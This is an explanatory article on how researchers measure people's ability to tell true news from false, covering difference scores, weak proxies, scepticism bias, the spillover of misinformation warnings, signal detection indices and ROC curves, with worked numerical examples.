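# Veracity discernment: measuring whether people can tell true information from false

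## How experiments test whether people can tell true claims from false ones

Veracity discernment is the degree to which a person accepts true claims and rejects false ones. A claim's veracity is whether it is true or false by a stated standard, most often the verdict of professional fact-checkers. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers began studying discernment mainly because they were concerned about online misinformation about elections, vaccines and public figures. They want to know who falls for it and whether warnings, games or lessons help. They use several measures that sound alike but capture different things.

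In the standard test of discernment, participants rate the accuracy of real headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers have found false. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles that used some version of this task, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated about 20 items on average, nearly always online, and in 294 of the 303 comparisons the same people rated both true and false news. They rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. In the 22 articles for which Pfänder and Altay had every individual answer, about 80 percent of participants gave true news the higher average rating, so most people show some discernment when a researcher asks them to judge accuracy.

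### One trial, step by step

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with all the usual parts. The researchers started with 15 false and 15 true headlines about COVID-19, obtained through a partnership with the Harvard Global Health Institute. Fact-checking sites such as Snopes, health experts and science websites had judged the false headlines to be false. The researchers chose the true headlines by outlet, taking them from reliable mainstream media.

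On March 12, 2020, the researchers recruited US adults through Lucid, an online survey supplier that matches its samples to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Of the 1,143 people who started, 853 used Facebook or Twitter and finished the survey. Each saw the 30 headlines in random order, laid out as Facebook posts with a picture and an opening sentence. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two yes-or-no questions to answer about every headline. One was "To the best of your knowledge, is the claim in the above headline accurate?" The other was whether they would consider sharing the story online. At the end, the researchers showed everyone the true headlines again and identified them as true.

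Afterwards the team realised that one "false" headline, about bats as the source of the virus, was misleading or unverified rather than untrue. Dropping it did not change the results, but the mistake shows how much these experiments depend on classifying claims correctly. Some researchers guard against such mistakes by using only clear-cut cases. Snopes had rated all 18 items in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* (2025) either "True" or "False", not a middle category such as "Mixture". But 39 percent of the studies examined in *A Scoping Review of Misinformation Research* (Scantamburlo and Zollo, 2026) gave no clear definition of misinformation.

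Political headlines need more preparation, because a set that flatters one party will make the other party's supporters look sceptical. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) brings together experiments in which researchers used pretest ratings to balance pro-Democratic and pro-Republican headlines. News also becomes dated quickly. *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation* (Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues, 2021) published a pretest of 224 headlines and warned that even these would be useful only for a short time.

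Answer scales vary too. The most common has four points, from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate", but researchers also use yes/no questions and scales of six or seven points. Pfänder and Altay found an average gap between ratings of true and false news of 1.28 standard deviations on four-point scales and about 0.9 on yes/no questions. Those studies also differed in other ways, so the scale may not be the cause, but the difference is still a reason to be careful when comparing raw scores across experiments.

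### Different questions about the same headline

One false headline used in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys* (Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) was "Hillary Clinton Filed For Divorce In New York Courts". A researcher could ask quite different questions of someone who has just read it.

Experiments measure belief by asking people whether a claim is accurate. The average of their answers over false headlines alone is false-claim belief, which measures how strongly or how often people accept false claims.

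Measuring discernment requires people's answers about true headlines, such as the 2016 opinion piece "I Ran the CIA. Now I'm Endorsing Hillary Clinton", as well as false ones like the divorce story. A reader who rejects the divorce story and accepts the opinion piece has told them apart, but one who rejects both may simply distrust the news.

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a person, policy or thing. Here, a researcher measuring attitude would ask readers how warmly they feel towards Clinton. A reader can dislike her without believing the divorce story, or believe it and feel sympathy for her.

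Sharing intention is whether people say they would share something. In one of the two experiments that Mosleh and colleagues drew on, participants said whether they would consider sharing an article if they saw it on Facebook. Sharing intention can differ from belief, since a reader might share a story as a joke, or believe it but consider it private. Sharing discernment is willingness to share true headlines minus willingness to share false ones. The order of questions matters. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), participants rated each headline's accuracy and then their likelihood of sharing it, both on six-point scales. Mosleh and colleagues excluded several of their own earlier datasets that used this order, reasoning that an accuracy question makes people more attentive to accuracy when they decide what to share. The COVID-19 trial avoided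 the problem by asking each group only one of the questions.

Engagement covers both recorded and intended actions towards content, such as clicks, likes, comments and shares. Clicking on the divorce story shows that the reader wanted to see more, but not that they believed it, since a doubter might click to check.

### The difference score

The commonest index of discernment is the mean rating of true claims minus the mean rating of false claims. Take an imaginary participant who sees 10 true and 10 false headlines and answers yes or no to the accuracy question. She calls 7 of the true headlines accurate and 3 of the false ones:

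7/10 − 3/10 = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

The score ranges from −1, for someone who gets every headline wrong, to 1, for someone who gets every headline right. A person who answers "accurate" every time scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a person who never answers "accurate" scores 0 − 0 = 0.

On a four-point scale, the calculation is the same but the range of possible scores is wider. Suppose her ratings add up to 31 for the ten true headlines and 19 for the ten false ones. The means are 3.1 and 1.9, so the difference is 1.2 on a range from −3 to 3. Dividing by 3 converts this to the yes/no range of −1 to 1 and gives 0.4 again.

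Some researchers reach the same quantity by another route. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) uses ratings from 1 to 5 and reverses those for false claims, so that a high number always means a more accurate judgement. If *T* is the mean rating of true claims and *F* the mean rating of false ones, and there are equally many of each, the average of the reversed scores is

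(*T* + 6 − *F*)/2 = 3 + (*T* − *F*)/2

This score equals half the difference score, plus a constant, so a result of 3 on such a scale means no discernment, although a reader might mistake it for average performance.

One person's score is less precise when it is based on fewer items. With 10 true and 10 false headlines, each judged yes or no, changing a single answer moves the score by 0.1. In the first wave of *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), an experiment on news posts presented out of context, each participant judged only two accurate posts and two out-of-context ones, so one odd post made up half of the participant's average for that type. Averaging over a large group removes much of the noise in individual answers, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of posts.

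To test an intervention, researchers compare difference scores between groups. If a control group averages 0.4 and a trained group 0.5, the estimated effect is 0.1. Because different patterns of answers can produce the same score, this figure does not show whether the trained group accepted more true headlines or fewer false ones. Some researchers therefore use indices from signal detection theory, which separate the ability to tell claims apart from a general tendency to answer "true" or "false".

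### What makes a proxy weak

A proxy is a quantity that researchers measure in place of the one they care about. Whether something is a proxy depends on the aim. If a health agency wants fewer people to believe that coconut oil kills the coronavirus, belief in that claim is the target, but if the agency wants people to judge health news well or to get vaccinated, the same belief is a proxy, and researchers have to justify using it.

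A proxy is weak if it can move while the target stays still. De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, showed participants made-up headlines about COVID-19 vaccines either once or several times. Repetition raised the average accuracy rating of the anti-vaccine headlines from 2.18 to 2.56. It had no corresponding effect on intentions to get vaccinated. Had the researchers stopped at the accuracy ratings, a reader could easily have inferred a harm to vaccination that the second measure did not show. (Intentions are themselves a stand-in for vaccination, of course.)

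Measuring only belief in false claims can overstate how much an intervention improves discernment, because the intervention may also lower belief in true claims. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) re-analysed seven studies and found cases in which ratings of false and true headlines fell equally, leaving discernment unchanged. In the US and Polish experiments reported in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), most of the interventions lowered belief in both false and true claims.

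Conversely, belief in false claims can stay the same while discernment changes. Suppose a lesson leads the imaginary participant to accept 9 true headlines instead of 7, while she still accepts 3 false ones. Her false-claim belief remains at 0.3, but her difference score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A researcher who had shown her only false headlines would report that the lesson had no effect.

A proxy can correlate with its target and still be a poor substitute for it. Mosleh and colleagues compared the fraction of survey participants willing to share each headline with the number of times Twitter users had shared it, and found a correlation of about .45. That is decent evidence that surveys can identify which headlines spread, but as they point out, an intervention that changes survey answers might still leave behaviour on Twitter unchanged. Two measures can also differ widely within one survey.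 In the COVID-19 trial, veracity shifted accuracy judgements by 0.66 standard deviations but sharing intentions by only 0.12, so treating sharing as a sign of belief would have suggested that participants could barely tell true headlines from false ones.

### What researchers have measured since 2016

Interest in "fake news" surged after the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election of 2016. Two surveys from the weeks after the election already involved most of the choices that later researchers faced. In one, conducted for BuzzFeed News, the polling firm Ipsos showed 3,015 US adults three true and three false election headlines each. BuzzFeed News reported that the false headlines fooled people about 75 percent of the time, but respondents also rated the true headlines accurate 83 percent of the time, a difference of only 8 percentage points. Both figures include only people who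 said they remembered the headline.

That filter works poorly. Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, surveyed 1,208 US adults at about the same time and included false headlines they had invented. About 14 percent of respondents recalled seeing these, compared with 15 percent for false stories that had actually circulated. They also scored each answer for correctness, with 1 for right, 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for wrong. Republicans did worse than Democrats on false headlines and somewhat better on true ones, though the second difference was statistically weak. Allcott and Gentzkow interpreted this as greater credulity in general rather than poorer judgement, which they could not have done using false headlines alone.

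The field then grew very fast. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that showed people misinformation with possible real-world consequences and measured their responses. It covers 759 studies from 555 papers, up to July 2022. Three of the studies are from 2016 and 312 are from 2021. The table gives the main outcomes; a study that recorded several outcomes is counted more than once.

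| Outcome | Studies | Share of 759 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the misinformation | 593 | 78.1% |
| Attitudes, for example towards a person or topic | 139 | 18.3% |
| Intention to share | 137 | 18.1% |
| Intention to act offline, for example to get vaccinated | 83 | 10.9% |
| Discernment between true and false items | 52 | 6.9% |
| Actual online behaviour other than sharing | 6 | 0.8% |
| Actual sharing online | 5 | 0.7% |
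| Actual offline behaviour | 1 | 0.1% |

Only one study measured offline behaviour, and it recorded how fast people tapped keys in a laboratory. None of the studies recorded whether participants voted or got vaccinated, although many of the papers cited such consequences as the reason for concern. Fewer than 7 percent of the studies included any delay between showing participants the misinformation and measuring their response.

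The figure for discernment is low partly because of how researchers analysed their data. Participants saw both true and false information in 340 studies, but only 52 of those studies reported a measure that combined the two. In the other 288, researchers could have calculated a difference score but did not publish one. Practice was changing by the end of the period. Murphy and colleagues found no report of discernment before 2019, and 48 of the 52 studies date from 2020 or later. In 2026, *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* called discernment the field's standard metric, but Alabri (2026), in *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, still describes ratings of false claims as the most common approach in health research.

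Studies are sometimes loosely described as tests of discernment even though they don't compare responses to true and false claims. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), a review of research on how people act on erroneous information, cites Murphy and colleagues for the view that the field relies so heavily on "veracity discernment tests" that it has learned too little about behaviour. The count of studies supports the criticism about behaviour, but most of those studies measured belief in falsehoods, and more than half showed participants no true claims.

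## Why disbelieving falsehoods is not the same as discernment

Someone who disbelieves everything will get a perfect score on a test made up only of false claims. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Striking the balance between fake and real*, asked 1,105 US adults about 16 statements, half of them true. Sixty percent rejected the false claim that monkeypox was a sham designed to force lockdowns, and the same share rejected the true claim that US crime had fallen to its lowest level in 27 years. If the researchers had asked only about false statements, they would have credited people for rejecting the monkeypox claim and missed the mistake about crime.

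### The case for measuring both

Guay and colleagues argue that researchers who test interventions should nearly always use true claims as well as false ones. They start from the view that people should hold accurate beliefs and share accurate content. Researchers who measure only belief in false claims in effect adopt a narrower standard, under which it doesn't matter whether anyone believes the truth.

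Rejecting a truth is also an error. Someone who disbelieves a report that COVID-19 vaccines work may well conclude that they don't, and so hold a false belief without having read any misinformation. Guay and colleagues consider this a growing problem in the United States, where politicians have spent years calling unfavourable coverage fake and trust in the news media is very low. They argue that failing to share true stories matters too. Nobody has a duty to share every true story, but what people see in their feeds depends largely on what their friends share, and true stories can displace false ones.

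True news is far more common than false news. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme, 2023) cites estimates that false information makes up less than 1 percent of the news people consume. If a warning makes readers more suspicious of all news, nearly all the claims they start to doubt will be true.

A test with only false claims can't separate good judgement from distrust of all news. Counting only the false stories people share creates a similar problem, since a very active user may share many of them simply because she shares a lot of everything. Guay and colleagues point out that some disinformation campaigns may aim to spread general distrust, as Russia allegedly did in 2016. If such a campaign worked, it would look like a successful intervention in a study that used only false claims.

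They illustrate the difference with a graph. The horizontal axis is an intervention's effect on belief in false claims and the vertical axis its effect on belief in true ones, which gives four possible combinations:

| Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Verdict from false claims alone | Verdict from the difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Helpful | Helpful |
| Falls | Falls | Helpful | Helpful only if belief in false claims falls more |
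| Rises | Rises | Harmful | Helpful if belief in true claims rises more |
| Falls | Rises | Harmful | Harmful |

Measuring belief in falsehoods and measuring discernment can lead to different conclusions about an intervention only when belief in true information and belief in false information move in the same direction. We would expect this from an intervention that makes people generally more suspicious or more trusting.

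### A warning in a feed of 100 claims

Suppose a reader's feed contains 95 true claims and 5 false ones. She accepts 80 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, which gives her 76 true beliefs and 1 false belief. After she sees a warning about misinformation, she accepts only 50 percent of the true claims and 5 percent of the false ones.

True beliefs lost: 95 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 28.5

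False beliefs avoided: 5 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.75

Since 28.5/0.75 = 38, the warning is worthwhile only if holding a false belief harms her at least 38 times as much as losing a true one. A researcher who measured only belief in false claims would report that the warning reduced it by three quarters.

The break-even figure depends heavily on the mix of claims. If *q* is the share of claims that are false, it is

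(1 − *q*)/*q* × (fall in acceptance of true claims)/(fall in acceptance of false claims)

If one claim in a hundred is false, the same warning is worthwhile only if believing a false claim is at least 198 times as harmful as disbelieving a true one. For someone whose feed is half false, it need only be twice as harmful. The average share of false news is therefore a poor guide to whether to warn the minority of people who see a great deal of it.

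The same arithmetic shows how much there is to gain from trust in true news. If the reader accepted 81 percent of the true claims instead of 80, she would gain 0.95 more true beliefs, which is almost as large a change as the one false belief she would lose by rejecting every false claim. Van der Meer and colleagues cite a simulation by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier in which small increases in acceptance of reliable news improved the overall quality of people's information more than reductions in acceptance of misinformation did.

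Guay and colleagues recommend analysing an experiment in two steps. Researchers first test whether the intervention changed the difference score. They usually do this with a regression on the ratings of individual headlines:

rating = *a* + *b* × true + *g* × treated + *d* × (true × treated)

Here "true" is 1 for a true headline and 0 for a false one, and "treated" is 1 for participants who received the intervention and 0 for the control group. The coefficient *d* is the change in the difference score. The standard errors have to allow for the fact that ratings by the same participant, or of the same headline, tend to resemble each other. If a whole group responded to the warning as the imaginary reader did, *d* would be

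(0.50 − 0.05) − (0.80 − 0.20) = −0.15

so the warning made discernment worse.

The next step is to look at true and false claims separately. In this case, acceptance fell by 0.30 for true claims and by 0.15 for false ones. An intervention that raised acceptance of false claims by 0.15 and did not change acceptance of true claims would also reduce discernment by 0.15, but would need a different remedy.

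Guay and colleagues allow that researchers may sometimes want to compare ratios instead of differences, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Before the warning, the reader was 4 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, and afterwards 10 times as likely. What she still believes is a little more reliable than before, but she believes much less. (Signal detection theory would treat almost the whole change as a greater readiness to answer "false".)

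### How sceptical people already are

Whether to make people more suspicious depends partly on whether they already doubt true news more often than they believe false news. Pfänder and Altay compared these two mistakes across 67 pooled articles. Participants rated true news much higher than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations on average, and the difference was in this direction in 298 of 303 comparisons. But they also doubted true news somewhat more than they believed false news. Pfänder and Altay call this a scepticism bias, and it averaged 0.32 standard deviations.

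To see why they needed a second measure, consider two imaginary studies. In one, participants accept 50 percent of true news and 20 percent of false news. In the other, they accept 80 percent of true news and 50 percent of false news. The difference score is 30 percentage points in both, but one group is too doubtful and the other too trusting. Pfänder and Altay therefore calculate an error for each kind of news, meaning the distance between the average rating and the best possible one. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *T* and *F* as the mean ratings of true and false news,

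scepticism bias = (1 − *T*) − *F*

The doubtful group scores 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 and the trusting group scores 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. In actual data, Pfänder and Altay report mean ratings, not weighted for sample size, of 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. The error is therefore 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news, so the bias is only 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

This lean towards doubt is much less uniform than discernment. It appeared in 203 of the 303 comparisons and, where individual answers were available, in 59 percent of participants, while 35 percent leaned the other way. In political news, it appeared only for stories that clashed with participants' own politics. It also varied with the method. The bias was 0.51 in studies with four-point scales, about 0.2 with yes/no questions and close to zero with seven-point scales. For headlines shown with a picture and an opening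 sentence, as on Facebook, it was more than twice as large as for headlines shown alone. The studies differed in other ways too, but these comparisons suggest that some of the doubt is a reaction to the social media format.

The choice of headlines may matter even more. Nearly all the studies took their false news from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Fact-checkers don't pick stories at random, and the ones they rate false may be easier to reject than the doubtful stories people usually see. Three of the 67 articles avoided this problem by collecting headlines automatically as outlets published them and having them checked soon afterwards. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were less discerning than average, and they erred towards believing false news rather than doubting true news. So we can't safely conclude that people in general are too sceptical. Pfänder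 and Altay say the bias probably depends on how researchers select false news.

*Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) found a lean towards doubt outside the usual headline test. The study asked 19,037 people in 19 countries to rate ten claims about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, all taken from fact-checkers. Respondents tended to answer "false" on claims that favoured Russia, whether or not they were true, but showed hardly any lean on claims that went against it. They were also not very good at telling true claims from false ones. They rated a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one about 62 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

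### Do warnings make people doubt true news?

Memory researchers met a similar problem earlier. In a typical experiment, participants witness an event and then read or hear an account of it that contains errors. Participants who are warned about the account resist the errors better, but they also reject some of its accurate details. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* describes this "tainted truth effect" and one explanation for it, that warned participants overcorrect and doubt anything the account might have mentioned.

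Van der Meer and colleagues looked for the equivalent in news. In January 2022, they randomly assigned 1,305 US adults to read one of five things:

- an article containing misinformation
- the same article followed by a fact-check
- a warning that misinformation is everywhere
- a media literacy message saying that misinformation can do harm but is fairly rare
- an unrelated article about the restoration of a painting

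The articles were about either climate change or the claim that a corrupt elite controls the media. Everyone then rated the credibility of four true headlines from 0 to 100.

People who read the warning or the misinformation found the true headlines less credible than the control group, who read about the painting. Participants who saw the fact-check after the misinformation did not differ detectably from the control group, nor did those who read the literacy message. Van der Meer and colleagues left out false headlines because most real news is true and false headlines might have made participants suspicious. This creates the reverse of the problem Guay and colleagues describe. The study can show that the warning lowered belief in true news, but not whether it lowered belief in false news by more.

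The US and Polish experiments from the previous section measured both. The researchers randomly assigned just over 2,000 people in each country to a control group or to groups that saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated three true statements and two invented ones on a four-point scale. In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician or outlet responsible lowered belief in the false statements by 0.35 points and in the true ones by 0.11, so discernment improved. News coverage that stressed the threat of misinformation without putting it in context lowered belief in the false statements by 0.14 points and in the true ones by 0.13, so discernment did not improve significantly. In Poland, the same kind of coverage made discernment worse. These effects were small, and in the United States they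 had disappeared when the researchers questioned participants again a week later. A parallel experiment in Hong Kong found no significant effects.

If we treat a fall in ratings as a proportional fall in acceptance, we can put the US results into the formula for the feed to get a rough estimate. With 95 true claims and 5 false ones, a false belief would have to be about 6 times as harmful as a lost true one for the fact-checks to be worthwhile, and about 17 times as harmful for the news coverage to be worthwhile. Both figures are well below 38, but they are still too large to take the benefit for granted.

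Hameleers and van der Meer compared conventional tips on spotting fake news with a version adding that most regular news can be trusted. Each version came in a general form and a form about the war in Ukraine. Participants marked 16 statements as true, false or "don't know". In the tests the researchers had planned in advance, none of the four messages changed belief in true statements, belief in false statements or overall accuracy.

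They did report a spillover in a later, exploratory analysis that accounted for people's trust in the media. The general warning lowered belief in true statements by 1.26 points on a scale from −8 to 8. But that estimate applies to a person whose media trust is zero, and in the model the effect shrinks by 0.30 for each extra point of trust. At the sample's average trust of 3.62, the effect is about −0.2. At most, this suggests that general warnings may make people who already distrust the media doubt true news even more.

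Spillover may depend on how precisely a message tells people what to doubt, which could explain these mixed results. A reader who learns only that misinformation is everywhere can't tell which claims to reject, whereas a fact-check identifies a particular claim. In memory research, according to *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, warnings that point out the misleading details reduce errors more than general ones do. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports an experiment in which short tips about telltale visual flaws helped people detect AI-generated images without making them more suspicious of real ones. Participants judged images alone, so they could apply the tips directly to each item. Few news headlines offer such reliable clues. A warning about a whole topic, like the Ukraine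 messages, tells readers which subject to be wary of but doesn't help them decide which claims about Ukraine are false.

Some researchers suspect that part of the spillover comes from the tests. APA's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that scepticism can increase when a study contains more false items than true ones. That may well explain some findings, but it doesn't fit the experiments above. Van der Meer and colleagues showed participants only true headlines, and participants in the US and Polish experiments saw more true statements than false ones. (The debate about inoculation games, which turns on the same issue, has produced a separate body of evidence.)

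### How much worse is a false belief?

Even if Guay and colleagues are right, the question of how to weigh the two kinds of error remains open. If both count equally and nearly all news is true, a reader with imperfect judgement does best to believe all of it. Before the warning, the imaginary reader judged 80 of the 100 claims in her feed correctly, accepting 76 true ones and rejecting 4 false ones. If she had believed everything, she would have been right about 95. Her original habits are preferable only if believing a false claim is at least 4.75 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

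Many people would accept that trade-off, and a much worse one for some falsehoods. People who believe a rumour that drinking methanol cures an infection could drink it and die. If the true claims a reader stops believing are mostly about sport and celebrities, even a ratio of 38 to 1 may seem acceptable. But a general warning doesn't let anyone choose which true beliefs to give up, and readers might also stop believing a health agency's advice not to drink methanol.

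People who stop believing a true statement don't always start believing it is false. In the study by Hameleers and van der Meer, between 21 and 54 percent of participants answered "don't know", depending on the statement. Someone who moves from "true" to "don't know" loses less than someone who moves to "false", but a researcher who offers only yes or no can't distinguish them. APA notes that reputable outlets sometimes use clickbait and sensationalism. A reader who becomes slightly less sure of a mostly true story because of its slanted headline may be showing healthy scepticism.

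The difference score gives a fall of one percentage point in acceptance of false claims the same weight as a rise of one point in acceptance of true claims. In a test with equal numbers of each, one false belief therefore matters as much as one lost true belief. In a feed with 95 true claims and 5 false ones, a false belief matters 19 times as much, because each percentage point covers 19 times as many true claims. Suppose a milder warning lowers acceptance of true claims from 80 to 75 percent and of false claims from 20 to 5 percent. The difference score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, but in the feed the reader loses 4.75 true beliefs and avoids 0.75 false ones. Anyone who considers a false belief less than about 6 times as bad as a lost true one would judge this a worse result.

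Guay and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a value judgement. They suggest that researchers could give true claims extra weight because true news is much more common. They also accept that some interventions have a narrower aim, such as reducing belief in false news regardless of what happens to belief in true news. They ask researchers to state their aim and their weights in a preregistration, a public plan filed before the experiment begins. Otherwise, a team could look at the results and then pick weights that make its intervention appear successful. For instance, if false claims count more than twice as much as true ones in the score, even the warning that reduced the imaginary reader's true beliefs by 28.5 counts as an improvement.

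Preregistration prevents that kind of manipulation, but it doesn't determine which weights are right. Two teams could preregister different weights in good faith and draw opposite conclusions from the same data. This is another reason to publish the effects on true and false claims separately, so that readers who disagree with a team's weights can apply their own.

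## Separating discernment from a general readiness to say "true"

The warning in the feed example lowered the imaginary reader's acceptance of true claims from 80 to 50 percent and of false claims from 20 to 5 percent, so her difference score fell from 0.60 to 0.45. She may have become worse at telling true claims from false ones, or she may judge claims as well as before but want to be surer before she says "true". Researchers use signal detection theory to distinguish these possibilities. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception, to measure how well people tell a signal from noise. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, explains how to apply it to news.

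### Two distributions and a cut-off

We can line up claims by how true they seem to a reader, with the least believable on the left. True and false claims both spread out along this line, because some of each sound ordinary and others sound absurd. The usual version of the theory assumes that each kind of claim follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, that both distributions have the same spread, and that true claims lie further to the right on average. Unless the reader is a perfect judge, the distributions overlap, so some false claims seem truer to her than some true ones.

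To answer "true" or "false", she also needs a cut-off. She accepts everything to the right of it and rejects everything to the left. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of true claims she accepts, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of false claims she accepts.

The two rates reveal where the cut-off lies. If she accepts 80 percent of true claims, the cut-off must be 0.84 standard deviations to the left of the average true claim, because 80 percent of a normal distribution lies to the right of that point. If she accepts 20 percent of false claims, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations to the right of the average false claim. The two averages are therefore 1.68 standard deviations apart. This distance is sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

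d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. A person who can't tell true claims from false ones has a d′ of 0.

Response bias, or c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

A positive c means a lean towards "false" and a negative c a lean towards "true". (Some researchers count spotting a false claim as the hit, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.)

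Before the warning, the reader's c was −½(0.84 − 0.84) = 0. Afterwards, z(*H*) = z(0.50) = 0 and z(*F*) = z(0.05) = −1.64, so d′ = 1.64 and c = 0.82. Her sensitivity barely changed, but she moved her cut-off much closer to rejecting everything.

The difference score can also make a shift in the cut-off look like an improvement. Suppose a credulous person accepts 95 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones. After a lesson, he accepts 79.5 percent of the true claims and 20.5 percent of the false ones. His difference score rises from 45 to 59 percentage points, but his d′ changes by less than 0.01.

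| Person | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Difference score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader before the warning | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Reader after the warning | 50% | 5% | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Credulous person before the lesson | 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Credulous person after the lesson | 79.5% | 20.5% | 0.59 | 1.65 | 0 |

For a given d′, the difference score is highest when the cut-off is at c = 0, where the two distributions cross, and it shrinks as the cut-off moves in either direction. With a d′ of 1.64, the score is 0.59 at c = 0, 0.45 at c = 0.82 and 0.12 at c = 2. Someone who rejects nearly everything will therefore have a low difference score even if she can tell true claims from false ones.

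Batailler and colleagues applied these indices to existing data and found effects that a single score would have merged. In two experiments by Pennycook and Rand, participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, had a higher d′. In the larger experiment and in the combined data, they also had a higher c, meaning they were somewhat more inclined to call any headline fake. In another pair of experiments, participants who had already seen a headline were more inclined to call it accurate, whether or not it was true. Repetition also lowered d′ in one of those experiments and in the combined data from both.

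People who describe themselves as sceptical don't necessarily have a high c. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) asked 634 people in Chile, nearly all university students, to judge COVID-19 headlines. They also measured "naïve scepticism", a habit of dismissing science and official sources without weighing the evidence. Participants who scored high on naïve scepticism accepted more false headlines and had a lower d′. The personality measures in the study had only small associations with c.

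We can't tell from a change in c why someone has become readier to say "true". Batailler and colleagues point out that repetition might lower the cut-off, or it might make every repeated headline seem truer without changing the cut-off. Both would produce the same hits and false alarms.

### The same discernment, three difference scores

Most studies use rating scales, which give people more ways to differ in how they respond. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, compare the problem to marking essays. When Higham moved from Canada, where the average mark was about 70 percent, to Britain, where about 62 percent was typical, he had to lower his marks, although he still thought the same essays were good and the same ones poor.

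A participant using a 7-point scale needs six cut-offs, one between each pair of adjacent ratings. Higham and colleagues held discernment fixed by setting two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, then calculated the mean ratings for three arrangements of the cut-offs.

| Arrangement of the cut-offs | Mean rating of true news | Mean rating of false news | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
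| Spread out evenly | 4.499 | 3.501 | 0.997 |
| Shifted towards low ratings | 2.748 | 1.564 | 1.184 |
| Close together, so that most ratings are 1 or 7 | 5.090 | 2.910 | 2.180 |

The difference score more than doubles between the first arrangement and the third, although neither leans towards "true" or "false".

Breaking the score into parts shows why. A mean rating on this scale equals 1 plus the share of claims above the first cut-off, plus the share above the second, and so on up to the sixth. The difference score is the sum of six yes/no difference scores, one for each cut-off. When the cut-offs are evenly spaced, these are about 0.02, 0.14, 0.34, 0.34, 0.14 and 0.02. The outer cut-offs contribute almost nothing because nearly all claims of both kinds fall on the same side of them. If all six cut-offs were where the distributions cross, each would contribute 0.38 and the total would reach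 its maximum of 2.30. People who use mostly 1s and 7s come close to this.

An intervention that only made people more decisive could therefore produce a large apparent gain. The demonstration shows that this can happen but not how often, and few interventions would move people from using the whole scale to using only its ends. Smaller shifts could still matter, since many reported effects are a fraction of a point. This problem is part of the dispute over whether inoculation games such as Bad News improve judgement. Higham and colleagues found only a shift in cut-offs in one dataset, whereas *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, reports better discrimination across 33 experiments.

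### The ROC curve and AUC

Higham and colleagues recommend an index that uses the order of the ratings and ignores their numerical values. To calculate it, a researcher turns the ratings into a series of yes/no judgements, starting with the strictest. At first, only a rating of 7 counts as accepting a claim. Then 6 or 7 counts, then 5 or more, until every rating counts. Each step gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. For the evenly spread cut-offs above, the rates are:

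| Ratings counted as acceptance | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 6 or 7 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.500 | 0.159 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.841 | 0.500 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| 2 to 7 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 1 to 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Someone who can't tell true claims from false ones produces a diagonal line from the bottom left to the top right. The better a person's discernment, the further the curve bows above that line. The area under the curve (AUC) ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discernment.

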